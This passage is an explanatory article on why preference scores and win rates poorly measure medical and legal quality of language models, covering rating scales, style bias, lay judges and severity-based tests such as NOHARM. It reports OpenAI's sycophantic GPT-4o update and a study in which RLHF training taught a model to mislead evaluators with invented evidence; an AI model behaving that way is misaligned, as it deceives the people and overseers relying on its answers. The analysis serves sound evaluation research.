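# Checking the quality of language models in medicine and law beyond preference scores

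## What a preference score is, and what quality means in medicine and law

A preference score, or win rate, is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which judges choose one language model's answer over another's. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers release new versions every few months, and a preference score is often the shortest summary of whether the new one is better. Doctors and lawyers now use these models for work in which a wrong answer can injure a patient or lose a client's case, so hospitals and law firms have to decide whether to accept each new version. A preference score is a poor basis for that decision, because readers can like a model's answers more even as its dangerous errors become more frequent.

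Suppose an organisation has 1,000 questions from medical and legal practice. Its current model, version A, and the proposed replacement, version B, have both answered all of them. Judges compare the two answers to each question without knowing which version wrote which, and they prefer B's answer in 63% of the comparisons. Whether B is an improvement depends on how the 63% came about and on what a doctor or lawyer would have wanted from the answers.

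### From a vote to a rating

Chatbot Arena made this kind of comparison familiar. The research organisation LMSYS opened the public website in 2023, and it now belongs to a company called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models side by side. In the site's early years, the visitor could then vote for either answer, declare a tie, or reject both as bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, so reputation cannot influence the choice. Arena gives voters the loose instruction to decide which answer "best fits your needs" (*How It Works*).

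Other comparisons choose their participants, prompts or judges differently. Wu, Wu and colleagues admit only clinicians to their platform, *MedArena* (2026), and a company testing a new version of its own model usually fixes the prompts beforehand. The verdicts can come from people or from another language model, and the method in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) works with either.

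Suppose that in the invented case B won 560 comparisons, A won 300, and 140 were ties. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a progress report on the site, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which gives B a score of (560 + 70) / 1,000, or 63%. An analyst who drops the ties gets 560 / 860, or 65%. The "both are bad" votes need more care than the ties, because counting them as ties gives each model half a win even when both answers would have harmed the patient.

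Chance also affects the figure. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points either way, so the votes are consistent with a true win rate of about 60% to 66%.

Leaderboards rarely print win rates alone, because they rank dozens of models that have not all met each other equally often. They print ratings, and most of them get the ratings from the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. Each model i has a strength s_i, a positive number, and

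P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If A has strength 1 and B has strength 1.70, B should win 1.70 / 2.70 of the time, which is 63%. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so multiplying both by ten would still give 63%.

To get figures that look like chess ratings, analysts take the logarithm of the strength and multiply it by 400. A gap of 400 points then corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, as *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks models by the things they build, spells out. For the invented case the sum is

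400 × log10(0.63 / 0.37) = 400 × 0.231 ≈ 92 points

With only two versions, this just restates the win rate. The model adds information when there are three or more. A computer finds the set of strengths that makes all the recorded votes most probable, and those strengths can then be used to predict the results of comparisons nobody has run. If a later version C also beat B 63% of the time, the odds would multiply (1.70 × 1.70 ≈ 2.9), the gaps would add to about 185 points, and C should beat A about 74% of the time. That prediction assumes that a single number can represent everything that makes people choose one model over another. The assumption is convenient for a leaderboard but hard to accept for a clinic, since a model can improve in tone and get worse at drug doses.

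A gap in points also can't be interpreted unless the publisher states the scale. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) interprets Arena's points using natural logarithms, so a 400-point lead means winning 73% of votes, rather than the 91% that base-10 logarithms would give. Arena has described multiplying its coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000, which it called a "purely cosmetic transformation". This doesn't change the ranking, but a reader who assumes the wrong scale will misjudge the size of every gap.

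| Win rate | Odds | Gap in points, base-10 scale | Gap in points, natural-log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 35 | 80 |
| 63% | 1.7 to 1 | 92 | 213 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 191 | 439 |
| 91% | 10 to 1 | 400 | 921 |

A newer version of a model can rate lower than the one it replaced. When LMSYS separated the votes for two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, the March version scored 1201 and the June version that had replaced it scored 1152. On the base-10 scale, that gap means the older version would be expected to win about 57% of direct contests. LMSYS could not say at the time whether users really preferred the older version or whether the voters and their questions had changed in between.

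### Why comparison caught on

The older way to test a language model is to give it an exam with an answer key. That works for multiple-choice questions and arithmetic, but not for a letter explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient or advice on whether to settle a lawsuit, because many answers could be good. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave this as a main reason for building the site of that name. They wrote that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes does not exist. They also worried that fixed exam questions leak into the text that models learn from, so a high score may reflect memorized answers.

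Chiang and colleagues asked visitors to choose the better of two answers rather than mark each one out of ten. Visitors might give the same answer different marks, and the researchers saw little hope of getting a large crowd to apply a common standard. Choosing between two answers doesn't require one. The method rests on the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 observation that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone.

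Recent evidence supports him. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models and found that voters rated both answers bad increasingly often over the months, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. Comparing is also quick. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), by Yang, Chen and colleagues, practising lawyers took less than half as long to compare two pieces of legal work as to score them against written criteria, and their comparisons matched the intended order of quality better than their scores did.

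The case for preference scores is serious, and anyone who dismisses them as a popularity contest has to explain those results. But comparisons only rank versions against each other, so the same 63% could come from two versions that are both safe to use or from two that no hospital should use with patients.

### What a professional means by a good answer

Public leaderboards offer rankings for professional fields. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, published before the company was renamed Arena, announced separate tables for "Medicine and Healthcare" and "Legal and Government", and one for expert-level prompts. Arena's help page says the expert table covers prompts "created by expert contributors", but according to LMArena, a language model infers the expertise from the wording of the prompt. Another model sorts the prompts by occupation. Nobody checks that the person voting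 on a medical answer has any medical training, so the medical table shows which answers people asking medical questions liked.

A physician or a practising lawyer reading the same answer would look for other things. The facts have to be correct, including doses, dates and the current state of the law. The answer has to include everything the person needs to make a decision, though it need not be long. It has to be safe to act on as written, even for someone who reads it only once. It should suit the person asking, since a dose that is right for most adults may be wrong for someone with failing kidneys, and a contract clause that is standard in New York may be void in California. It should also be clear about uncertainty, so that the reader can tell settled knowledge from a guess and knows when to get help from a person.

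Written standards for professional work cover similar qualities. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for language models, groups the criteria in its legal and financial benchmark into 11 categories, including accuracy, process transparency and risk disclosure.

These qualities are hard to judge from results. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because the facts or the judge were against it, and a weak one can win because the law was plainly on its side. In medicine, too, patients sometimes recover after bad advice and die after good advice. To be fair, evaluators therefore have to judge an answer by its content and the information the model had, at least until there are enough cases for luck to even out.

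### Saying the wrong thing and leaving out the right one

Errors are either of commission (stating or recommending something wrong) or of omission (leaving out something that was needed).

A 68-year-old who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, writes that her knee has been painful all week and her stools have been black since yesterday, and asks which painkiller to buy. An answer that recommends ibuprofen contains an error of commission, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Another answer might advise against ibuprofen, suggest paracetamol at the normal dose, and explain how to rest the knee, but never mention the stools. Every sentence in it could be true, but it would not tell her that she needs urgent care today because black stools in someone on warfarin can mean bleeding in the gut.

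In a legal example, the owner of a small company received a summons and complaint in a United States federal lawsuit 15 days ago and asks a model whether the claim against the company is weak. The usual deadline for a response is 21 days after service. An answer that gives the deadline as 60 days is wrong but plausible, because 60 days is the period for a domestic defendant who agreed to waive formal service. An answer that skillfully explains the claim's weaknesses but leaves out the deadline fails by omission. The reassured owner may let the remaining six days pass without responding, and the company may then face a default judgment in a case it could have won.

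All four are severe errors, meaning errors that could cause serious harm to a patient or client who acted on the answer. Some are harder to catch than others. A knowledgeable reader can spot a wrong drug name in the text, but a judge comparing two answers may well overlook a missing warning if both left it out, and would then choose whichever answer explained the knee better.

This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A preference score measures fairly well which answer the judges liked better. Calling the result "medical quality" or "legal quality" is a further claim that needs its own evidence. Agreement among the judges does not provide that evidence because, as Yang and colleagues note, raters can agree closely when they are all responding to the same surface features.

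### Evidence beyond the vote

Expert review is the most direct way to assess the answers themselves. People qualified to do the work, such as physicians or practising lawyers, judge what the model wrote. They often score each answer with a rubric, a written list of criteria that add or subtract points. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, is a well-known example. The legal rubrics that Yang and colleagues used award points for elements a good answer should contain and subtract them for faults such as invented material, so missed points roughly indicate omissions and deductions indicate commissions. A rubric makes omissions easier to catch than a vote does, because a criterion such as "tells the patient to seek urgent care" is written down before anyone reads an answer that lacks it. Expert hours are expensive, so many organisations hand part of the scoring to a model grader,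 a language model that scores or compares other models' answers.

An answer can also be right for bad reasons. Many current models write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that precedes the final answer and that the developer may show in full, in summary or not at all. A trace audit is a structured reading of these traces that records errors by kind and severity. It might find that a model misread a lab value but still reached the correct treatment, and the same mistake could harm the next patient. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, call for tests of this general sort, covering clinical reasoning and the safety of the process as well as final outputs. Trace audits are limited by faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer, because even a well-ordered trace may leave out the deciding factor.

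In a task-based test, the model, or a person using it, has to complete a realistic job, and the testers judge the result rather than the text. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes one in which models must retrieve patient data, order tests and prescribe medications. When a person takes part, the test can also expose failures that reading the answers would not reveal, such as a user missing a good warning because it came in the ninth paragraph.

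Even a realistic test leaves out many of the conditions of everyday work. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) warns that many claims of physician-level performance come from narrow benchmarks or controlled evaluations that lack the uncertainty, missing information and complicated workflow of everyday care. Trials in practice test the model during real work, ideally with a comparison group, and record what happens to the patients, the clients and the people doing the work. These trials are slow, and a new version of the model may be released before the trial of the old one ends.

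A non-inferiority test is the natural statistical way for an organisation to use this evidence to choose between A and B. It checks whether the new version is worse than the old by no more than a margin set in advance. To apply the test to severe errors, the organisation must write down, before seeing any results, how many additional dangerous answers per 1,000 it would tolerate in exchange for answers people like better.

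## What a win rate between two versions leaves out

Suppose physicians and lawyers check all 2,000 answers in the invented case and find 10 severe errors in A's answers and 20 in B's. B is then the more popular version even though it makes twice as many severe errors, and an ordinary comparison can produce this result.

### One vote per case, however bad the error

A judge casts one vote per case, however much the two answers differ in quality. Version B gains a vote for explaining a knee exercise more clearly than A, and loses one for telling a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen, provided the judge notices the error.

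Suppose the judges missed B's ten extra severe errors. A second panel catches them all, and B loses a case it had won for each one. B's score falls from 630 to 620 out of 1,000, or from 63% to 62%. The sampling margin is about three points, so the drop looks like chance. For the drop to match the margin, B would need about 30 extra severe errors, with the panel catching each one and B losing a case for it.

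A larger test wouldn't solve this. With 100,000 cases the margin of error shrinks to about 0.3 points, but the people approving the model still see only that the panel preferred B 62% of the time. Nobody observes the 63% that B would have scored if the panel hadn't penalized its errors.

The size of the trade is easier to see in votes. B won 560 comparisons and lost 300, a net gain of 260 preferences, in return for ten more severe errors. That is 26 preferences per error. Someone who thinks 26 slightly better explanations are worth one more patient with an untreated bleed should choose B, but few hospitals would agree to that if anyone put it to them in those terms. (The counts of 10 and 20 are small enough for luck to matter too, and a decision about replacing A has to allow for it.)

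### Depth, detail and bold type

Assuming that the second panel caught every error is optimistic. Real judges respond to many features of an answer. Wu and colleagues have recorded some of these features on MedArena, where clinicians vote on answers to their own questions. In April 2025, soon after opening the site, they reported over 1,200 preferences from over 300 clinicians. The most common reason clinicians gave for a choice was the answer's "depth and detail", at 32%.

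By November 2025, Wu and colleagues had collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, but only 153 came with a written reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail. About a fifth concerned accuracy, so clinicians said they chose an answer because it was more accurate in roughly 30 votes.

Many clinicians probably thought both answers were correct and voted on other differences, so their votes don't show that they don't care about accuracy. Detail can also affect safety. One clinician preferred an answer because its instructions covered patients with psoriasis. Others caught plain errors, including a reference that seemed not to exist.

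The time clinicians spent reading is more worrying. Their median time on a pair of answers was 55 seconds, and only about a tenth took longer than five and a half minutes. The median preferred answer was 4,386 characters long and the median rejected one 3,804. Together that is about 1,350 words, which take more than five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Most clinicians must have skimmed, and a reader who skims can easily miss that a warning has been left out.

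Formatting also affects the votes. Wu and colleagues added style features to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the effect of formatting alongside each model's strength. Bold text raised an answer's chances of winning (coefficient 0.63), and lists lowered them (−0.40). Preferred answers tended to be longer, but length made no clear difference once the other features were included. On the usual logistic scale, a coefficient of 0.63 means that if two answers are otherwise equal, one with an advantage of one standard deviation in bold text wins about 65% of the time. The uncertainty is large, from about 57% to 73%, but the central estimate is bigger than B's lead over A.

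Bold text and lists are therefore confounders. They influence votes and differ between models, so an analyst can mistake their effect for quality. Their effect on MedArena's ratings was limited. Ratings with and without the style correction had a correlation of 0.96, although the correction moved the top model to third place. Formatting could distort a comparison of two versions from one developer more, because the developer can change a model's formatting in an update that improves little else.

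To isolate the effect of style, researchers have to change the style and keep the content the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by having a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, as did several preference models, which are programs that predict which answer a person would choose. Developers use these models in training and to compute win rates without human judges.

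The programs' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated features, while a strong preference model clearly favoured them. But in 2,500 ordinary comparisons from a dataset for training such programs, human annotators had picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. These results are compatible because a list in ordinary data often goes with a better-organised answer, whereas the rewriting added only the list. A program that learns from ordinary data can therefore learn to reward the list itself, which is one of several biases that make a win rate from a model grader harder to trust.

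### Errors that sound right

An error can lower a model's win rate only if judges notice it, and confident wording makes that less likely. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) showed this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, asked paid online workers to mark the errors, and carefully checked a sample themselves. The workers' reported rate of factual errors was too low by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for answers written without either instruction, and 22 for authoritative ones.

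Ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). The researchers couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings, since people may perceive good answers as more assertive. In a separate analysis of quality ratings, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

In medicine and law, the best available answer is sometimes that the evidence on a drug interaction is unclear and a pharmacist should check, or that the outcome depends on a document the lawyer hasn't seen. Raters may well prefer an answer that confidently makes something up.

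Developers can make the problem worse by training on such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's judgments of a model's answers, trains a second program to predict those judgments, and then adjusts the model so that its answers score highly with that program. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with a small model and a scoring program trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They tested the model on questions about long passages. Evaluators could see the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two possible answers was correct.

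After the training, evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when arguing for wrong answers, which removed many of the signs by which people had recognised its errors.

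The model was very small by current standards and the evaluators had limited time, so the effect may not be the same size for a physician reviewing a current model without time pressure. But the researchers also trained a version with actual correctness as the reward, and it misled people far less when it was wrong. This suggests that training on imperfect human approval caused the effect. If B's developer trained it on preferences, a high preference score is partly evidence that the training worked.

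### What lay judges make of wrong advice

Wu and colleagues contrast MedArena with the general Arena site, where most users are laypeople. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well laypeople can judge medical answers. They took 150 questions from an online health forum, generated an answer to each with a language model, and had four physicians rate the model's answers for accuracy. They then chose 30 answers by the forum's doctors, 30 accurate model answers and 30 inaccurate ones, and showed random selections to 300 people across three experiments.

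Participants who didn't know the source rated the inaccurate answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as inclined to follow them. When other participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer, they were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. Length can't explain the ratings, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

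Two details qualify the result. An answer counted as "low accuracy" if most of its ratings from physicians were "maybe" or worse, so not every such answer was dangerous. The doctors' answers were also brief forum posts, and one that the researchers print as an example is full of typos, so the model's fluent answers had weak competition.

Legal advice produces a similar pattern. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in the UK advice on traffic, planning and property law. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's, and a second experiment confirmed this. The researchers measured willingness to act, not whether the advice was right, so they didn't show that people prefer bad law. In one of their examples, a neighbour is about to knock down a house without permission. The lawyer's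 advice cites section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 and the model's cites section 196. Few people without legal training could say which section applies, so most would have to choose on other grounds, and their votes would be little evidence of which advice is right.

Laypeople sometimes prefer the worse treatment. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about three patients. Both chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis. One recommended the treatment in clinical guidelines, and the other recommended what local doctors often prescribe instead: antibiotics for a common cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for a toddler, an injection for a tension headache. Most participants chose the second chatbot for at least two of the three patients. They did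 so because they compared the advice with the incorrect care they were used to, not because they were careless or swayed by formatting.

Raghunath and colleagues showed another 100 people the correct advice with a short explanation added, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold isn't one. This small change was enough to shift preferences towards the guideline treatment.

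Even the identity a chatbot presents can affect whether users catch errors they are able to spot. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), Indian community health workers faced clear-cut cases in which the chatbot was sometimes wrong. When it presented itself as coming from the health department, they trusted 90.5% of its correct advice and only 9.1% of its incorrect advice. Under another framing, they accepted correct and incorrect advice at nearly the same rate.

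Not every surface feature has this effect. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports on people who used chatbots to look up answers, some of which were wrong. A warmer tone had no significant effect on how often wrong answers misled people. People who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot was wrong, while people who knew more about chatbots did better.

Few raters are likely to say they are unqualified to judge an answer. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 95.4% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. Respondents also rated it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, 79% for health advice and 77% for legal advice. But in experiments by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious, uncertain answers got the worst ratings. People may want honest uncertainty in general and still rate an answer lower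 for expressing it.

Some errors also come to light only after the vote. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about legal advice from AI, describes a user who nearly failed to serve a defendant because the model had made up the court's address. Such posts are unverified and don't show how common these errors are. But a made-up address looks as good on the page as a real one, so a judge who votes right after reading has no chance to discover the error.

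### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which good results from users led the company to release a worse model. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and within days restored the previous version because the new one was too sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

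Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. These reactions include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.

OpenAI's experienced testers, who spend time talking to each model, were less happy. Some reported that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't measure sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to set against the favourable results. OpenAI went with the users' votes despite the testers' unease.

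The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If that is right, user approval influenced both how the model was trained and the judgment that the training had gone well.

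In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, human judges chose the more sycophantic answer only about half the time. But judges who are indifferent to flattery won't vote against a version that contains more of it, so the win rate may not reflect the increase.

This could hurt the company owner with a summons on the desk. If the owner writes that the claim is obviously nonsense and asks for confirmation, they may well prefer warm agreement over an answer that begins with the six days left to respond. OpenAI published no figures on medical or legal errors in the withdrawn version, so nobody outside the company can say whether such errors became more frequent. The company did change its rules and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when A/B tests look good.

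### The wrong questions and the wrong judges

A win rate is an average over a set of questions, so it can hide a serious weakness on some of them. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 invented cases are routine and 100 contain a hazard, such as a patient on warfarin or a deadline that is already running. Counting ties as half a win, B could score 594 on the routine cases and 36 on the hazardous ones, and its total would still be 630. Its win rate would be 66% on the routine cases but only 36% on the hazardous ones, where much more can go wrong.

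Developers' announcements seldom contain enough detail to rule this out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), published when the model was released in February 2025, gives three win rates over GPT-4o: 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0%. The 63.2% is for professional queries, according to both DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*, an unofficial model profile, and CometAPI, a vendor's page. The 56.8% is for creative work and the 57.0% for everyday questions. The professional figure is almost the same as B's by coincidence.

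A reader could infer that OpenAI's testers preferred the new model in all three categories. If the testers resembled the reader's staff and asked similar questions, that would be a good reason to try the model.

OpenAI described the win rate as the percentage of queries on which testers preferred GPT-4.5, but didn't say who the testers were or how many queries they judged. With 200 professional queries, the margin of error would be nearly seven points either way, and the lead over the other two categories could be luck; with 2,000, the margin would be about two points. The professional queries might have been about cardiology or contract law, but they might equally have been about marketing emails and spreadsheets. The win rate also doesn't show which errors the testers saw or missed.

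OpenAI did report errors separately on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4.5 gave wrong answers to 37.1% of them, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. This is evidence of improvement that a win rate could not provide. But GPT-4.5's right and wrong answers add up to 99.6%, so it almost never declined to answer. It made fewer mistakes because it answered more questions correctly, and it was hardly more likely to decline when it lacked the answer, as a patient with an unusual question would need it to do.

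In April 2025, Wu and colleagues added GPT-4.5 to MedArena, where clinicians ask their own questions. It did well but was not significantly better than GPT-4o. It had fewer votes than the older models, so they could have missed a real advantage. Even so, the votes offer little support for using OpenAI's 63.2% to predict the opinions of a hospital's own doctors.

### What a win rate measures well

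People are good at recognising answers that fail in obvious ways. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question, and the raters scored it below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. The raters also penalised unnecessary refusals and failures to follow formatting instructions. If B has started refusing reasonable requests or straying off topic, its win rate will probably fall, and a few hundred comparisons may be enough to detect the drop.

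People's preference for reading one version over another also matters in practice. When MedArena's clinicians explained their votes on questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity. A patient who can't follow an explanation may not act on it. The participants in Bangalore rejected correct advice until someone added a sentence of explanation.

For these purposes, the judges should be the people who will use the answers, and the questions should be ones that those people ask. If specialists have found two versions of a patient leaflet equally accurate and complete, patients' preference is a sensible way to choose between them.

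## Defining the task, the errors that count and the test cases

Specialists can't judge whether two versions are equally accurate and complete until someone has decided what the organisation will use them for. An answer complete enough for a cardiologist may be dangerous to give to a patient. Validation therefore starts with a written claim that a test could disprove. That claim determines which errors to count and which cases to collect.

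### A claim that a test could refute

The claim "Version B is safe and accurate for medical questions" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify who will ask the questions, what they will do with the answers or how many mistakes are compatible with "safe", so almost any result would be consistent with it. A clinic could test this claim instead: when nurses in its primary-care practices use version B to draft replies to adult patients' written questions about their medicines, no more than 10 drafts in 1,000 contain an error that could cause severe harm if the patient acted on it.

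The second claim specifies the user, the task, the setting and the tolerable rate of severe errors, and changing any of them would require a different test. A test on questions about children would have to include cases with doses based on body weight. If patients used B directly, no nurse would be there to add a missing warning. The error rate in the claim is for drafts that a nurse has not yet corrected, so it describes the model alone. Testing a claim about the replies that patients finally receive would require including nurses in the test.

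In law, the claim "version B is good at legal research" has the same defect. A New York firm could test a narrower claim about the first memos on deadlines and defences that version B writes when the firm's junior lawyers give it a newly served federal complaint. The claim would be that no more than 10 memos in 1,000 state a wrong deadline, leave out one that is already running, or rely on a case that doesn't exist or that a higher court has overruled.

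The limit of 10 severe errors in 1,000 cases is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable in return for the model's help. A test can't supply it, and the organisation has to set it before seeing any results. The limit also determines the minimum size of the test. If a model makes no severe errors in n independent cases, its true rate of severe errors is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A limit of 10 in 1,000 therefore needs at least 300 cases without a severe error, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs 3,000. If the model makes one severe error, the limit of 10 in 1,000 needs about 470 cases.

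### How the objective can reverse a ranking

A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen now. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) had two models, the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B and the medically specialised Med42-v2-70B, write summaries of the same 200 hospital admissions from the clinical notes. A language model, blind to which model had written which summary, then compared each pair separately on several objectives.

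One objective was to leave out as little as possible of what the notes supported and the physician's own summary had included. The judge preferred Med42 on this objective in 98 admissions and Llama in 48. Another objective was to add as little as possible of what the notes contained but the physician had left out. The judge preferred Llama on this objective in 159 admissions and Med42 in 21. The judge picked a winner on each objective in 135 admissions, and chose different models for the two objectives in 102 of them.

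The likely reason is that Med42 wrote down more. It recovered 2,700 of the 6,301 supported facts in the physicians' summaries, compared with 2,091 for Llama, but it also added 4,829 supported facts that the physicians had left out, compared with 3,574 for Llama. A hospital would have a reason to choose Med42 if local doctors complain about missing diagnoses, or Llama if they complain that they can't find the diagnosis among the details.

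When the objective was overall clinical quality, the judge preferred Med42 in 86 admissions and Llama in 77, with 37 ties. Med42's preference score was therefore 52%, a difference from 50% that chance could easily produce. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the two models were interchangeable.

Dua and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory, not as clinical validation, because a language model did the judging. A language model also counted the facts, although five clinicians who checked 40 of its decisions agreed with 38. It is unknown how often physicians would reverse their own preferences, but the counts also show the trade-off between omissions and additions.

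### What makes an error severe

In medicine, an organisation can borrow a definition of harm. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses the World Health Organization's five classes, from no harm to death. As the paper describes them, harm is severe if it requires a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life expectancy, or causes major lasting damage or loss of function.

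Raters also need to know whether an error counts as severe when the serious harm it could cause is rare. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) defines severity by the consequence if it occurs, not by its probability. Advising someone to take ibuprofen with warfarin is therefore a severe error, even though most people who combine them once will not bleed to death. If severity also depended on probability, each rater could apply a private estimate of the odds.

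Omissions also take more work to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that in legal drafting, a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation but can find a missed controlling precedent only by redoing the research. With a rubric, experts do that research once per test case instead of once per answer.

Refusals count as errors too. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission and harm from commission separately, and gives the worst omission score to a model that refuses to engage with the patient's situation at all. A model that declines to answer avoids every error of commission, so a test that scored only those errors would not penalize refusal.

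### NOHARM, a test built around severity

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn such definitions into a test. Its researchers, a different group from MedArena's, started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary-care doctors had asked specialists for advice about real patients. Physicians picked 149 candidates, and specialists approved 100 for the test, ten in each of ten specialties. To protect the patients, physicians changed ages, lab values and other details that didn't affect the medical question.

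The researchers then used eight language models to list actions a doctor might take in each case, both good and bad. The models proposed 17,278 actions, which the researchers reduced to 4,249 by merging duplicates. Three physicians rated each action, giving 12,747 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9 that combines whether the action's benefit outweighs its harm and how serious a mistake would be.

| Rating | If the model recommends the action | If the model leaves it out |
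|---|---|---|
| 9 | Correct | Severe omission |
| 8 | Correct | Moderate omission |
| 7 | Correct | Mild omission |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain, no harm recorded | Uncertain, no harm recorded |
| 3 | Mild commission | Correct |
| 2 | Moderate commission | Correct |
| 1 | Severe commission | Correct |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it drops one level.

In one test case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. A strong answer would be to cancel the next dose, involve her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. A weaker answer would be to go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

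The current version of the paper, from July 2026, covers 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The clinical tools did best. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing and found a 37% potential for severe harm. The weakest model's rate was about two-thirds of that. This comparison matters much more for a clinic whose patients would otherwise wait months for a specialist than for one with a specialist on site.

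The severe-error rates describe potential harm in selected cases, not injuries in practice. Requiring unanimity lowers the count of severe errors, but the automated grader can raise it because it often marks an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, so some of the 80% may reflect a difference of opinion about how much a consultation should spell out. This is a reason to specify the expected level of detail in the claim. A nurse drafting for patients probably wants every follow-up step written down, while a specialist asking a narrow question may not.

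The main NOHARM score also combines errors of different severity, giving each mild error a weight of 1, each moderate error 8 and each severe error 24. The researchers chose these weights because they produced stable rankings, not because they judged 24 mild errors to be as bad as one severe error. A hospital that disagrees with the weights can look at the number of severe errors alone.

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, had somewhat different results. The highest rate of potential severe harm among its 31 models was 22.2%, and safety correlated only moderately with scores on existing knowledge benchmarks. According to the current version, it remains unclear whether gains in knowledge make advice safer. Neither version justifies a hospital substituting an exam score for a count of severe errors. The paper's randomised study of 101 physicians is a separate matter because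 it concerns people working with a model.

### Severity in legal work

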